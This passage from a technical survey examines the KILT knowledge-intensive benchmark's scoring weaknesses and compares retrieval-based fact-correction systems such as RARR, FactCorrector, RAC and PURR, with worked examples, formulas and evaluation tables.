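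Wang and colleagues report no KILT scores for CoRAG, the system with the best answers, so it has no result on whether its answers come with evidence. They explain that its evidence is spread over the whole chain of searches and is hard to fit into the single ranked list that the benchmark requires. They also left out ELI5 and Wizard of Wikipedia because they consider the measures for long answers unreliable.

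CoRAG's submission shows that the official server still accepted entries around January 2025. It isn't clear whether the server still does, or whether a newer system has beaten these scores. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Library for Knowledge Intensive Language Tasks*, Meta has archived the code repository, which was last changed in March 2022.

### How recent papers use KILT

Recent papers often take questions and text from KILT without using its leaderboard. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) uses the KILT versions of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA alongside four other question sets. Von Däniken and colleagues drew 10,000 items from each of FEVER, HotpotQA and Natural Questions to compare 27 RAG set-ups. Wang and colleagues also searched KILT's Wikipedia text to answer questions from sets outside KILT. Some questions in one of these sets, Bamboogle, need more recent information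 than KILT's Wikipedia snapshot contains, which gave an advantage to rival systems that searched the live web.

Fleshman and Van Durme (2025), in *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks*, cut the benchmark down much further. They kept the 1,000 pages that KILT uses most often as provenance and trained a small set of add-on weights for each page. Their system chooses which add-on to use as it writes, so it uses no retrieved text. Nine datasets remained, with Zero Shot RE reduced to 116 items and WNED-WIKI to 237. They reported scores as a percentage of what the same model achieves with the correct add-ons. The design suits their question, but choosing among 1,000 popular pages is far easier than searching 5.9 million.

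Two papers that both report "results on KILT" may therefore have little in common. Before comparing their numbers, a reader should check which datasets each paper used, how much text its system searched, and whether the score requires the system to supply evidence.

### Good pages that count as wrong

In the *Jaws* example, the article on Steven Spielberg is enough to answer the question because it covers both the film and his birthplace, but the provenance set still requires the article on the film. A system that returned Spielberg's page first and another good biography second would get no KILT points.

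Rassin, Fairstein and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval*, measured what happens when a test marks only some of the good evidence. They built a dataset of 1,196 queries, such as "names of first world war camoufleurs", and tried to find every relevant passage in the introductions of Wikipedia articles. GPT-4 labelled the passages, and human raters agreed with it 84.7% of the time. On average, a query had about 50 relevant passages.

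They then ranked twelve retrieval systems twice, once with all the labels and once with a single labelled passage per query. To compare the rankings, they counted how many pairs of systems had changed places. Let $n$ be the number of systems and $D$ the number of pairs in the wrong order. The error rate is

$$100 \cdot \frac{D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

When Rassin and colleagues picked the labelled passage at random from all the relevant ones, 3.2% of pairs of systems were in the wrong order. In practice nobody can do this, because it would require finding all the relevant passages first. Annotators usually look at what an existing retriever has found. When Rassin and colleagues imitated this, the error rate rose to 19.2%. One word-counting system, QLD, came top when a similar system, BM25, had picked the passages, and last when certain vector systems had picked them. Each comparison excluded the system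 that had picked the passages. Large differences were less likely to be reversed, but even among pairs whose difference was highly significant with full labels, 17.1% were in the wrong order.

These figures come from a different dataset. The error in KILT may well be smaller, because a typical KILT question has fewer relevant passages than a query asking for a list of people, and KILT counts any passage on a marked page as correct. But the crowd workers Petroni and colleagues hired to find missing evidence also chose mostly from what a few retrievers had found. A narrow lead in R-precision, such as the KGI system's 63.71 over SEAL's 63.16 on Natural Questions, is therefore weak evidence of better retrieval.

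Song and colleagues also believe that KILT's annotators left relevant passages unmarked, and they filled the gaps in their training data with passages from DPR. With five passages per question, this raised the answer scores on all five of their datasets, for example from 87.36 to 89.27 on FEVER. With ten passages, however, the scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA fell slightly, so the experiment only weakly supports their view. They add that some pages marked as evidence in FEVER are missing from KILT's snapshot. If any of those pages are marked as evidence in the test set, no system can get full marks for them.

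KILT scores also give no credit for evidence from outside Wikipedia. HyperAI's *Open Domain Dialog On Kilt Wizard Of* lists an F1 of 17.28 for Sphere, a large collection of web pages, and 15.66 for a matching Wikipedia entry. Sphere's KILT-F1 is 0 because it returned none of the marked pages, while Wikipedia's is 7.57.

### Evidence that the answer may not depend on

The score can also be too high, because KILT's main measures check only whether a system found the right page, which can be thousands of words long. A system that returned Spielberg's article because of a passage about his later films would get full credit for a question about his birthplace. Petroni and colleagues point out that their scoring scripts can also check individual paragraphs, but the leaderboard's KILT scores use whole pages.

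A more serious problem is that the KILT score doesn't test whether the answer was based on the pages. Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that a system's evidence could come from anywhere, even a different system, and that this is hard to detect. A rough calculation from their results shows how much this could matter. Suppose someone submits BART's FEVER verdicts, which it produced without any evidence, together with the pages found by the shared retriever. BART is right 78.93% of the time and the retriever's R-precision is 74.48. If their successes are independent, the KILT score would be at most 0.7893 × 0.7448, or about 59. Claims that need several pages would lower it by a few points, but it would still be about as good as RAG's 53.45.

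On Natural Questions the same trick would have scored only about 13, because BART had memorised so few of the answers. It raises scores more as models memorise more. Wang and colleagues could have attached their re-ranker's top pages to CoRAG's answers and got a respectable KILT score. But those pages come from a search with the original question, and the answer may depend on passages the model retrieved later in the chain.

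### Right answers in the wrong words

Matching words is a crude way to judge an answer. On Zero Shot RE, the BERT reader with DPR had an accuracy of 6.93 but an F1 of 37.28, so many of its answers must have overlapped with the accepted one without matching it exactly. TriviaQA lists almost 29 accepted answers per question on average and HotpotQA only one, so a correct answer that is worded differently is more likely to be counted as correct on TriviaQA.

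Scoring answers directly against the labels lowers the scores of modern assistants more than those of older systems, because assistants tend to reply in full sentences. *Efficient Tuning of Large Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2025) describes a test on seven KILT datasets in which a Llama model received three retrieved documents per question. Its unadjusted scores were often close to zero on every dataset except ELI5. An adjustment raised them so much that the paper calls the new scores significantly inflated. Neither set of scores is a good measure of how often the model was right.

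A language model can judge the answers instead, but it may accept wrong ones. Von Däniken and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade answers to HotpotQA questions. It accepted between 52% and 57% of them, while only 21% matched the reference answers. They attribute the difference to the judge's mistakes, which probably explain some of it. But their comparison with the references counted even differences in capitalization as errors, so the judge may also have accepted good answers that the comparison rejected.

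KILT scores are least informative for long answers. HyperAI's *Open Domain Question Answering On Kilt Eli5* includes an entry that answers every question with a random answer from the training set. Its ROUGE-L is 15.45, higher than RAG's 14.05. Copying the answer to the most similar training question scores 18.66, higher than BART with DPR. The best entry listed scores 24.53, only about nine points above random answers. An explanation can raise its ROUGE-L by using common words and a typical style without answering the question, so differences of a few points on ELI5 are close to meaningless.

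### Answers from memory

KILT's snapshot dates from 2019, and current models have trained on much more recent text. Their training data probably includes most of the facts in the benchmark, and perhaps the published training and development answers too. According to the README file on PyCoder's Weekly, strict limits on submissions discourage people from tuning their systems to the hidden test answers. These limits don't prevent a model from answering with facts it learned in training, such as who directed *Jaws*.

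Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had an exact match score of 38.2 on HotpotQA without retrieval. RAG scored 26.97 in 2020 with all of Wikipedia to search, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of HotpotQA questions. With retrieval, GPT-4o reached 45.8, so most of its score did not require looking anything up. In von Däniken and colleagues' experiments, much smaller models that answered HotpotQA questions after an incomplete search were still right 23% to 46% of the time.

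A high answer score on KILT is now weak evidence that a system uses a knowledge base well. The KILT score is of limited help, since a model can answer from memory and still return the right page. Experiments that alter the page, like those Huang describes, can show whether the model's answer came from the page or from memory.

The KILT score also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. On Natural Questions with vector retrieval, the three models that von Däniken and colleagues tested, Apertus, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5, were right 23.9%, 24.2% and 24.3% of the time. A KILT-style score, which counts only right answers with complete evidence, can be calculated from their results and is 13.9%, 16.5% and 16.1%. Their own measure also gives credit for declining to answer when the search has failed, and on it the models score 16.4%, 41.4% and 49.6%. Apertus almost always answered, whatever the search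 had found. Neither of KILT's scores would show this, though it matters to someone choosing a model to check medical text.

### Answering and repairing are different tasks

KILT tests whether a system can answer with evidence, but not whether it can repair a flawed text. No item contains a draft with a mistake, and no score depends on what a system changes or leaves alone.

Even in FEVER, the dataset closest to correction, the output is a single label. Given the claim that Steven Spielberg was born in Cleveland in 1946, a system gets full marks for answering "refuted" and retrieving Spielberg's page. It doesn't have to work out that the city is wrong and the year is right, or write a corrected sentence that keeps the year. Studies of correction therefore need other measures, including whether a system preserves the parts of a claim that were already right.

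KILT results are still useful for choosing parts of a correction system. An R-precision of 92.3 on FEVER means a retriever can usually find the right Wikipedia page for a short claim that stands alone. Sentences in a real draft are often longer, make several claims, and refer to people as "she" or "the director", so a system has to process the draft before it can search for evidence.

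## How a finished text is checked and repaired

Most systems that repair a finished text go through the same steps:

1. Turn the draft into questions or short claims that a search can handle.
2. Search a knowledge base for passages about each one.
3. Judge whether the passages agree with the draft.
4. Rewrite whatever the passages contradict.
5. Check the new version and start again if it still has errors.

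Many systems leave out the last step. Mistakes in the first step are hard to recover from because a system never looks up a claim it has missed. A wrong verdict in the third step can do more damage, as the system may then replace a true statement with a false one.

### RARR, from draft to corrected text

RARR, a post-hoc system by Gao and colleagues, uses PaLM, a large general-purpose language model, for most of the work. The prompts to PaLM include a few worked examples of each step.

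One draft from Gao and colleagues concerns India's 7th Central Pay Commission, which reviewed the pay of central government employees. The draft names Justice Ashok Kumar Mathur as the commission's head and says, "It was created in 2014 and submitted its report in 2016." The report was actually submitted in 2015. Gao and colleagues print only the draft, the corrected text and one piece of evidence, so the questions and intermediate answers given here are illustrations.

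PaLM first writes questions about everything in the draft that needs checking. It does this three times, with some randomness, and RARR pools the questions because a single attempt might overlook something. For this draft they might be:

- Who headed the 7th Central Pay Commission?
- When did India set up the 7th Central Pay Commission?
- When did the 7th Central Pay Commission submit its report?

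RARR searches with questions rather than the draft's own sentences, because searching with those sentences tends to turn up pages that repeat the draft's mistakes. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a draft named California as the state that produces the most peaches. A search with that sentence turned up an article that made the same claim, while a search with the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" turned up a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

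For each question, RARR takes five pages from Google Search and cuts them into snippets of four consecutive sentences that don't cross a heading. A smaller model scores each snippet's relevance to the question, and RARR keeps the highest-scoring one. A user can also limit the search to a trusted collection. For the pay commission, RARR found a snippet that dates the commission's appointment to February 2014 and the report to 19 November 2015.

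PaLM then compares the draft with one snippet at a time. It answers the question first according to the draft and then according to the snippet, and decides whether the two answers match. The draft and the snippets agree that Mathur is the head and that the year of creation is 2014, so RARR does not change those parts. For the date of the report, the draft implies 2016 and the snippet implies 2015.

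This check protects text that the evidence doesn't contradict. When Gao and colleagues turned it off, PaLM had to revise the draft to fit every snippet. One draft stated that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The snippet was about invasive marine species in general and described ships' ballast water as a major route for them, and PaLM changed "ocean currents" to "ballast water".

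If the answers disagree, PaLM identifies the words at fault and rewrites the text, changing as little as possible. Here it replaces 2016 with 2015. RARR then counts the characters the edit inserted, deleted or replaced, and rejects the edit if the count is above 50 or above half the length of the original text. The pay commission edit changes one character out of 131.

The limit stops PaLM from replacing the draft with a paraphrase of the snippet. It also prevents RARR from properly repairing a draft that rests on a false premise, because such a draft needs a complete rewrite.

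RARR then compares the edited text with the next snippet, and it uses each snippet only once. Suppose the last snippet describes the government accepting the commission's report in 2016. If PaLM treats 2016 as the date of the report, it may change 2015 back to 2016, and RARR won't compare the text with the earlier snippet again.

Finally, RARR attaches a report of up to five snippets as evidence. It picks the set $A$ that best covers the questions $q_1, \dots, q_N$:

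$$\text{Cover}(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{e \in A} S(q_i, e)$$

Here $S(q_i, e)$ is the relevance score of snippet $e$ for question $q_i$. Only the best snippet for each question counts, so near-copies add little. With ten snippets there are only 252 ways to choose five, and RARR can try them all. The score measures whether a snippet is relevant to the question, not whether it supports the text, so if RARR has rejected an edit as too large, the report may well include the snippet that contradicts the draft.

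RARR usually keeps claims it finds no support for. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some of these claims need no source, while others are hallucinations that an editor should remove.

### Splitting the text into atomic claims

A list of questions can miss claims in the text being checked. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) discusses an answer that calls Mount Rainier one of the world's most dangerous volcanoes. The model used to write questions generated one about the mountain's height, which the answer didn't mention, and none about the danger.

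The main alternative is to split the whole text into atomic claims, short sentences that each state one checkable piece of information. FActScore (2023), FacTool (2023) and SAFE (2024) established this approach as a way to find or count errors, and designers of correction systems then adopted it. FActScore has a language model judge each claim against Wikipedia passages, then calculates the text's factual precision, the share of its claims that the knowledge base supports.

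The pay commission draft contains three claims:

- Justice Ashok Kumar Mathur headed India's 7th Central Pay Commission.
- India created the 7th Central Pay Commission in 2014.
- The 7th Central Pay Commission submitted its report in 2016.

If the first two have support and the third doesn't, the draft's factual precision is 2/3. The figure depends on how finely a system splits the text. A splitter that also listed "The 7th Central Pay Commission was in India" would raise it to 3/4 without any change to the draft.

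Each claim has to make sense alone, because a search for "It submitted its report in 2016" would find nothing useful. After splitting a text into claims, systems usually have a language model replace pronouns and incomplete names (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025, *FactReasoner*).

Yan and colleagues built FIDES, a correction system that handles pronouns before it extracts claims. A language model splits the answer into sentences and writes out the subject of each one in full. It then splits each sentence into atomic claims, called "sub-facts". FIDES searches Bing with each sub-fact, looks at five pages and keeps the most relevant four-sentence passage. If the passage conflicts with the sub-fact, a model edits the answer. One answer placed Mount Rainier in Oregon, and FIDES changed this to Washington.

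FIDES then groups the evidence by the sentence it belongs to and removes duplicates. This helps when one sentence needs several sources. For a sentence about Mount Rainier, one page might show that experts consider the volcano dangerous and another that many people live nearby.

However, splitting a sentence into separate facts can lose the connection between them. Evidence that the volcano is dangerous and that people live nearby doesn't establish that it is dangerous because people live nearby. A system that checks the two facts separately could approve the sentence even if the "because" were wrong.

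Yan and colleagues use a draft's claims as search queries, but Gao and colleagues warn that this finds pages that repeat the draft's errors. Searching with claims makes a system less likely to skip part of the text, though neutral questions are more likely to find contrary evidence. A system could get most of both benefits by splitting the text into claims and then turning each one into a question.

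### Weighing passages that disagree

A search often returns passages that contradict each other. Many claim checkers use a language model to judge each claim against the passages, and Marinescu and colleagues point out that such methods typically assume the passages don't conflict. Their system, FactReasoner, calculates how likely each claim is to be true given all the evidence. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) added a step that rewrites the text.

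FactReasoner treats every claim and passage as a variable that can be true or false. Each claim in the draft starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, which favors neither outcome. A passage from a reliable source starts at 0.99, and developers can set a lower value for less reliable sources.

A language model then compares passages with claims. For each pair, it decides whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. FactReasoner also needs a number for how sure the model is. It uses the probability $p$ that the model gives to the word "entailment" or "contradiction" as its output, so the developer needs a model that reveals these probabilities. The system ignores pairs with no bearing on each other and gives every other pair the following weights:

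| Passage | Claim | Weight if the passage entails the claim | Weight if the passage contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | $p$ | $1-p$ |
| True | False | $1-p$ | $p$ |
| False | True | $p$ | $p$ |
| False | False | $p$ | $p$ |

A false passage has the same weight whether the claim is true or false, so it gives no information about the claim. To find the posterior, the claim's probability given the evidence, the system multiplies the weights for each combination of true and false. It then adds up the products for the combinations in which the claim is true and divides by the sum of all the products.

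Take the claim that the commission submitted its report in 2016. Suppose one page gives 2016 and entails the claim with $p = 0.8$, and another gives November 2015 and contradicts it with $p = 0.9$. (The numbers come from an example by Marinescu and colleagues.) If the claim is true, the combined weight is

$$0.5 \times (0.99 \times 0.8 + 0.01 \times 0.8) \times (0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9) = 0.0432$$

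If the claim is false, it is

$$0.5 \times (0.99 \times 0.2 + 0.01 \times 0.8) \times (0.99 \times 0.9 + 0.01 \times 0.9) = 0.0927$$

The posterior is 0.0432 / (0.0432 + 0.0927), or about 0.32, so the claim is probably false. The fullest version of FactReasoner also compares the passages with each other. In the example by Marinescu and colleagues, a third passage has no direct bearing on the claim but contradicts the second passage. This raises the posterior to 0.59, so the claim is now probably true.

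The calculation depends heavily on treating passages as independent evidence. Suppose the third passage is replaced by a second web page that repeats the 2016 date, again with $p = 0.8$. The posterior rises to 0.64, and the system accepts the wrong date. The system removes duplicate passages, but it cannot detect that two differently worded pages copied the same mistake. Giving both pages a starting probability of 0.5 would lower the posterior to 0.24, but a developer would have to know in advance which pages should get the lower figure.

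FactCorrector labels a claim True if its posterior is above 0.5, False if it is below 0.5, and Unverified if it is exactly 0.5. In practice, a claim is Unverified when the system has found no passage that bears on it, because a linked passage almost always moves the posterior away from 0.5. Even a single reliable passage that entails a claim with $p = 0.51$ is enough to label it True.

The system then lists the False and Unverified claims. For each False claim, it adds every linked passage, including any that support the claim. A language model uses this list to rewrite the draft. In an example with five claims, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues label two True, two False and one Unverified. The model tries to correct the two False claims using their seven linked passages and is instructed to drop the Unverified claim.

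FactCorrector calculates the factual precision of the new version. If precision has risen, it keeps the new version and repeats the process until precision reaches a target the developer has set. If precision hasn't risen, it discards the new version and stops.

This rule prevents the system from accepting a version that its own checker scores lower, but it also rewards deletion. If a draft has six True claims, two False and two Unverified, its precision is 0.6. Deleting the False and Unverified claims raises precision to 1 without correcting anything, even if the Unverified claims were true.

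Checking the new version with the same model and sources also tends to repeat the first check's mistakes. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, try to reduce these mistakes by using more varied sources and judges. Their system, MECV, checks up to ten claims in a news summary against the original article, Wikipedia and the open web. Two models from different companies, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, judge the claims. A third, Qwen-Plus, extracts the claims and rewrites the summary, so no model judges its own work.

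Xie and Ni describe the ideal correction of a summary $S$ as the version $S'$ that minimises

$$\alpha \cdot \text{NED}(S', S) - \beta \cdot \text{Sem}(S', S) + \gamma \cdot H(S')$$

NED measures how much of the wording has changed, Sem measures how similar the meaning is, and $H$ measures how much the new version still contradicts the evidence. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight these three terms. MECV makes a small local edit only when the evidence against a claim passes a threshold, and doesn't solve this equation. The equation is still a good description of the trade-off in any correction method. A large $\gamma$ corresponds to removing more contradictions but rewriting more of the text.

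### One search for the whole draft

*RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) uses a much simpler design. It searches once, with the user's original question, then ranks and shortens the documents it finds. A language model splits the draft into atomic claims, and RAC uses the same documents for every claim.

If a RAG system wrote the draft, the model next labels each claim True, False or Not Mentioned, and RAC corrects only the False ones. If a model wrote the draft from its weights alone, RAC skips the labels and sends every claim through correction. Li and Flanigan use the labels for RAG drafts because most claims in them are already right, and rewriting those claims can introduce new errors. In both cases, the model then revises the full draft to match the corrected claims.

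RAC corrects each claim separately, while FactCorrector gives its rewriting model all the flagged claims and the linked passages together, so the model can use a passage about one claim to fix another. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also describe RAC as correcting each claim from only the documents retrieved for it, but in Li and Flanigan's paper all claims share one set of documents.

A single search takes little computation, but it may miss facts that the question didn't ask about. If the user asked only who headed the pay commission, the documents might name Mathur without giving the date of the report. If the draft was written with RAG, RAC would then label the 2016 claim Not Mentioned and keep it. Li and Flanigan tried removing all such claims, but this gave worse results in early tests. FactCorrector would try to remove the 2016 claim. Removal might be preferable for clinical text, but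 when checking an obscure biography against Wikipedia, it would probably delete too many true statements.

In *CRITIC* (2023), the model writes an answer and then uses an outside tool, such as a search engine, to critique it without first splitting the text into claims. The process stops if the critique indicates that the answer is correct. Otherwise the model writes a new answer and critiques that one, up to a set number of rounds. In each round it writes a new search query and can refer to its earlier attempts. This method suits short answers, which contain few claims to separate. In a long answer, the model has to choose which part to check next.

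CRITIC uses an outside tool, unlike methods in which a model checks its draft unaided. In Chain-of-Verification, for example, a model writes questions to check its draft, answers them and revises the draft. As Huang notes, these answers come from the same knowledge as the draft. They can expose an inconsistency, but a model that has learned a wrong date will probably repeat it.

### Editors that learn by repairing damaged text

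Instead of prompting a large model, a developer can train a small one to edit. This requires many examples of a flawed text, the relevant evidence and the corrected text, which are expensive to collect by hand. Chen, Pasupat and colleagues (2023), in *PURR*, made the examples in reverse, by starting with correct text and damaging it:

1. They took about 6,000 questions and searched the web for each one.
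2. A ranking model picked out up to four highly relevant passages per question. The other passages served as distractors.
3. GPT-3.5 summarised the relevant passages, and the summary became the correct text.
4. GPT-3.5 then planted errors in the summary, such as wrong dates, wrong names and swapped roles.
5. A small model learned to turn the damaged text back into the original with the help of four passages.

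One summary was about Dan Campbell, whom the Detroit Lions had appointed head coach. The damaged version made him an assistant coach and changed his 23 years of experience in American football to 19. If a question had fewer than four relevant passages, Chen and colleagues added distractors to reach four, which taught the editor to ignore irrelevant evidence.

To correct a new text, PURR generates questions and searches for passages much as RARR does. Its editor then uses all the evidence to make a single edit. For example, it can take the date of the first French driving licence from one page and the date of the first American one from another, whereas RARR would need two edits. The editor encodes each passage separately and combines the results as it generates the corrected text, so the evidence doesn't have to fit into one long prompt.

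The training method assumes that the evidence is right. Each correct text is a summary of the passages, so the training data contains no example in which the editor should favour the draft over a relevant passage. The editor is also trained only on the kinds of error that GPT-3.5 inserted, which may differ from those a model makes by accident.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also trained a small editor, but on FactCorrector's corrections. Their training set is part of VELI5, a collection of 17,522 answers to questions from the ELI5 forum. About half are popular answers written by people, and the rest are false answers written by a language model. An editor trained on FactCorrector's corrections can also learn its mistakes. PURR avoids this problem because its creators already have the undamaged text.

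### Checking while the model is still writing

Some systems intervene before the draft is finished. Self-RAG (2023) trains a model to decide when to search by producing special markers, which Huang calls reflection tokens, as it writes. Corrective RAG (2024) uses a small trained evaluator to grade the retrieved documents, and filters out or corrects poor ones before the model uses them. Both can stop a bad passage from causing an error, but the finished text still needs checking. EVER checks each sentence before the model writes the next, which should help keep an early mistake from shaping the rest of the answer.

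### What correction costs

Li and Flanigan timed several systems on short biographies. The table gives each system's total time as a multiple of the time a RAG system needs to write the biography without correction.

| System | Searches | Time |
|---|---|---|
| RARR | One per question | 70 times |
| *CRITIC* | One per round, for three rounds | 10 times |
| EVER | Three per sentence | 150 times |
| RAC | One | 3.9 times |

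They ran the competing systems themselves, and part of the gap comes from differences in set-up. When all the systems used the same documents and language model, the figures fell to 8.1 for CRITIC and 98 for EVER. The order is still consistent with the number of searches. A chatbot user would be unlikely to accept a wait 70 times as long, but a publisher checking a reference article overnight might.

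RARR needs seven calls to a language model for the pay commission draft, given three questions and one disagreement. It uses three calls to write questions, three to compare answers and one to edit. The number of calls grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

FactCorrector's computation grows much faster because it compares every claim with every passage, including those it found for other claims. With $n$ claims and $m$ different passages, it needs about $n \times m$ calls for the comparisons alone. If it finds three passages per claim and none are duplicates, a draft with 20 claims requires 20 × 60 = 1,200 comparisons, and one with 40 claims requires 40 × 120 = 4,800. Checking the revised text requires a similar number again. The probability calculation itself took less than 0.05 seconds in the tests by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues.

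Marinescu and colleagues also describe a version of FactReasoner that compares each claim only with its own passages. This would take 60 comparisons for the 20-claim draft, but it misses evidence retrieved for a different claim. The fullest version, which also compares the passages with each other, would need up to 3,540 comparisons on top of the 1,200. A checker that shows a model one claim and its passages together needs only about 20 calls.

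A trained editor corrects a text in one call, however many claims the text contains. Chen and colleagues report that PURR takes about 2 seconds to edit a statement on a single graphics card, while RARR takes about 40 seconds on dozens of specialised chips. Creating PURR's training examples cost about $250, so training it soon becomes worthwhile for anyone with many texts to correct. The single call covers only the edit, and PURR must still write questions and search the web for every text.

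## Controlled tests of correction

In a controlled test, researchers give one or more correction systems the same drafts and compare each text before and after correction. The result depends heavily on what they count, because the easiest way for a system to remove errors is to delete text.

### Measuring a correction

Gao and colleagues measure attribution one sentence at a time. Human raters read each sentence of the corrected text alongside up to five snippets of evidence and decide whether the snippets support all of it. Let AIS (short for "attributable to identified sources") be 1 if the evidence $A$ fully supports a sentence $s$ and 0 otherwise. For a corrected text $y$ with $|y|$ sentences,

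$$\text{Attribution} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{s \in y} \text{AIS}(s, A)$$

A system could easily game this measure by replacing the draft with any page it had retrieved. Attribution would be 100% even if the page and the draft were about unrelated subjects, because the page would support every sentence copied from it.

For this reason the test also measures preservation. Raters decide whether the new version completely keeps the intent of the original text $x$, which gives a 1 or a 0. A program then compares the characters:

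$$\text{Preservation} = \text{Intent}(x,y) \cdot \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(x,y)}{\text{length}(x)},\; 0\right)$$

Lev is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn $x$ into $y$. RARR's correction of the pay commission draft changes one character out of 131 and keeps the intent, so its preservation is 1 − 1/131, or 0.99. EFEC, the editor that Thorne and Vlachos built in 2021, cut the same draft to one sentence about the year the commission was created. Raters gave that sentence full marks for attribution and none for preservation.

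The harmonic mean of attribution $a$ and preservation $p$, $2ap/(a+p)$, is close to zero if either score is, and the pasted page would score 0.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues count claims instead of sentences in their tests of FactCorrector. If a text has $n$ atomic claims and the knowledge base supports $S$ of them, then

$$\text{Pr} = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R@K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Pr} \cdot R@K}{\text{Pr} + R@K}$$

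Pr is factual precision. $R@K$, or recall at $K$, measures whether the text contains enough supported claims, and $K$ is the median number of claims per text. Suppose $K$ is 10 and a draft has ten claims, six of them supported. Precision, recall and $F_1@K$ are all 0.6. If an editor deletes the other four claims, precision rises to 1, recall stays at 0.6 and $F_1@K$ rises to 0.75. If the editor corrects them instead, all three measures rise to 1. Correcting unsupported claims therefore gives a higher $F_1@K$ than deleting them, but deleting them still gives a higher score than leaving the text alone. $F_1@K$ also doesn't measure how much of the original content is preserved, so an editor that replaced all ten claims with ten supported claims about something else would also score 1.

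### RARR against earlier editors

In 2022, Gao and colleagues had language models write 150 test passages for each combination of model and task. The tasks were factual questions from Natural Questions, yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA that require a chain of reasoning, and conversations from QReCC. They compared RARR with EFEC and with LaMDA, a dialogue model that does its own searching and revises its own replies. EFEC received the evidence that RARR had found, so any difference between RARR and EFEC comes from the editing.

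The table shows results for passages written by PaLM for the first two tasks and by LaMDA for the third. The rows for unedited drafts are calculated from the attribution scores before editing and a preservation score of 100.

| Task | Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 35.4 | 35.4 | 100 | 52.3 |
| | EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
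| | LaMDA | 18.3 | 30.4 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| | RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| StrategyQA | None | 24.5 | 24.5 | 100 | 39.4 |
| | EFEC | 24.5 | 51.7 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| | LaMDA | 15.8 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| | RARR | 24.5 | 31.5 | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| QReCC | None | 13.2 | 13.2 | 100 | 23.3 |
| | EFEC | 13.2 | 48.7 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| | LaMDA | 16.0 | 27.1 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| | RARR | 13.2 | 28.3 | 78.1 | 41.5 |

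On Natural Questions, the harmonic means work out as

$$\text{RARR: } \frac{2 \times 43.4 \times 83.1}{43.4 + 83.1} = 57.0 \qquad \text{EFEC: } \frac{2 \times 48.3 \times 10.4}{48.3 + 10.4} = 17.1$$

EFEC raised attribution more than RARR on every task, but it fully kept the intent of only 16% of the Natural Questions passages and 6% of the reasoning chains. It was trained on single sentences, and it often condensed a whole passage into one sentence or dropped the end. Gao and colleagues concede that neither older system was designed for this task, so the comparison doesn't show that RARR was the best editor possible at the time.

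The unedited drafts are a tougher comparison. On Natural Questions, RARR scored less than five points above the unedited drafts, while EFEC and LaMDA scored well below them. RARR's lead over the drafts was larger in conversations, at about 18 points.

Even after correction, more than half of the sentences in the Natural Questions passages lacked full support, partly because of the search. RARR was good at finding evidence about particular films, people and events, but it struggled with statements such as "Video games require electricity", which are so obvious that few pages state them. Hand editing showed that much better results were possible. Gao and colleagues edited 30 passages until the evidence supported everything in them, and still preserved 88% of the text, which gave a harmonic mean of 93.6 for support and preservation.

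Huang uses the same comparison to argue that tests of revision should separately report the claims that gained support and the supported content that survived. That seems right, because people will weigh them differently. Gao and colleagues give the example that preserving the original content matters less in a dialogue system, where many different replies would be acceptable.

### Which parts of RARR mattered

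To find out what each part of RARR contributes, Gao and colleagues removed or replaced parts one at a time. They scored these versions automatically, with an entailment model in place of the raters and the character comparison alone as the measure of preservation. The automatic score is more generous (it gives the full system an attribution of 54.9 on Natural Questions, where raters gave 43.4), so these harmonic means are only comparable with each other:

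| Version | Natural Questions | StrategyQA | QReCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RARR | 68.1 | 60.0 | 43.1 |
| No agreement check | 62.8 | 60.0 | 41.2 |
| Whole draft as the search query | 63.8 | 46.4 | 34.0 |
| Each sentence as a search query | 67.8 | 61.2 | 32.6 |

Without the agreement check, RARR makes more edits. On Natural Questions, this lowered preservation from 89.6 to 82.6, as expected, but it also lowered attribution from 54.9 to 50.6. When RARR searches with the whole draft, the results cover the general topic rather than the doubtful details, so it finds little to correct and changes less than 2% of the text.

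Searching with each sentence appears to work about as well as searching with RARR's questions on two of the three tasks, but part of that success came from Wikipedia. PaLM's answers often read like Wikipedia articles, so their sentences are easy to match to Wikipedia pages. When Gao and colleagues excluded Wikipedia from the search results, the sentence version fell by 7.5 points on Natural Questions, while the full system fell by 3.8.

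Sentence queries also score too well when they retrieve pages that repeat a mistake. In the peach example, the sentence query found support for the draft's outdated claim about California, so RARR left the draft unchanged, and it would get full marks for both attribution and preservation. The neutral question led RARR to change the text, so that version gets a lower preservation score and a lower score overall.

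### When the rest of the text depends on the error

Correcting one fact can leave a text inconsistent. One StrategyQA draft addressed whether Homer Simpson needs two hands' worth of fingers to count to five. It stated that he has five fingers and concluded that one hand is enough. RARR found an article on four-fingered cartoon characters and changed the number to four, which improved attribution, but it left the conclusion as it was, so the reasoning no longer held.

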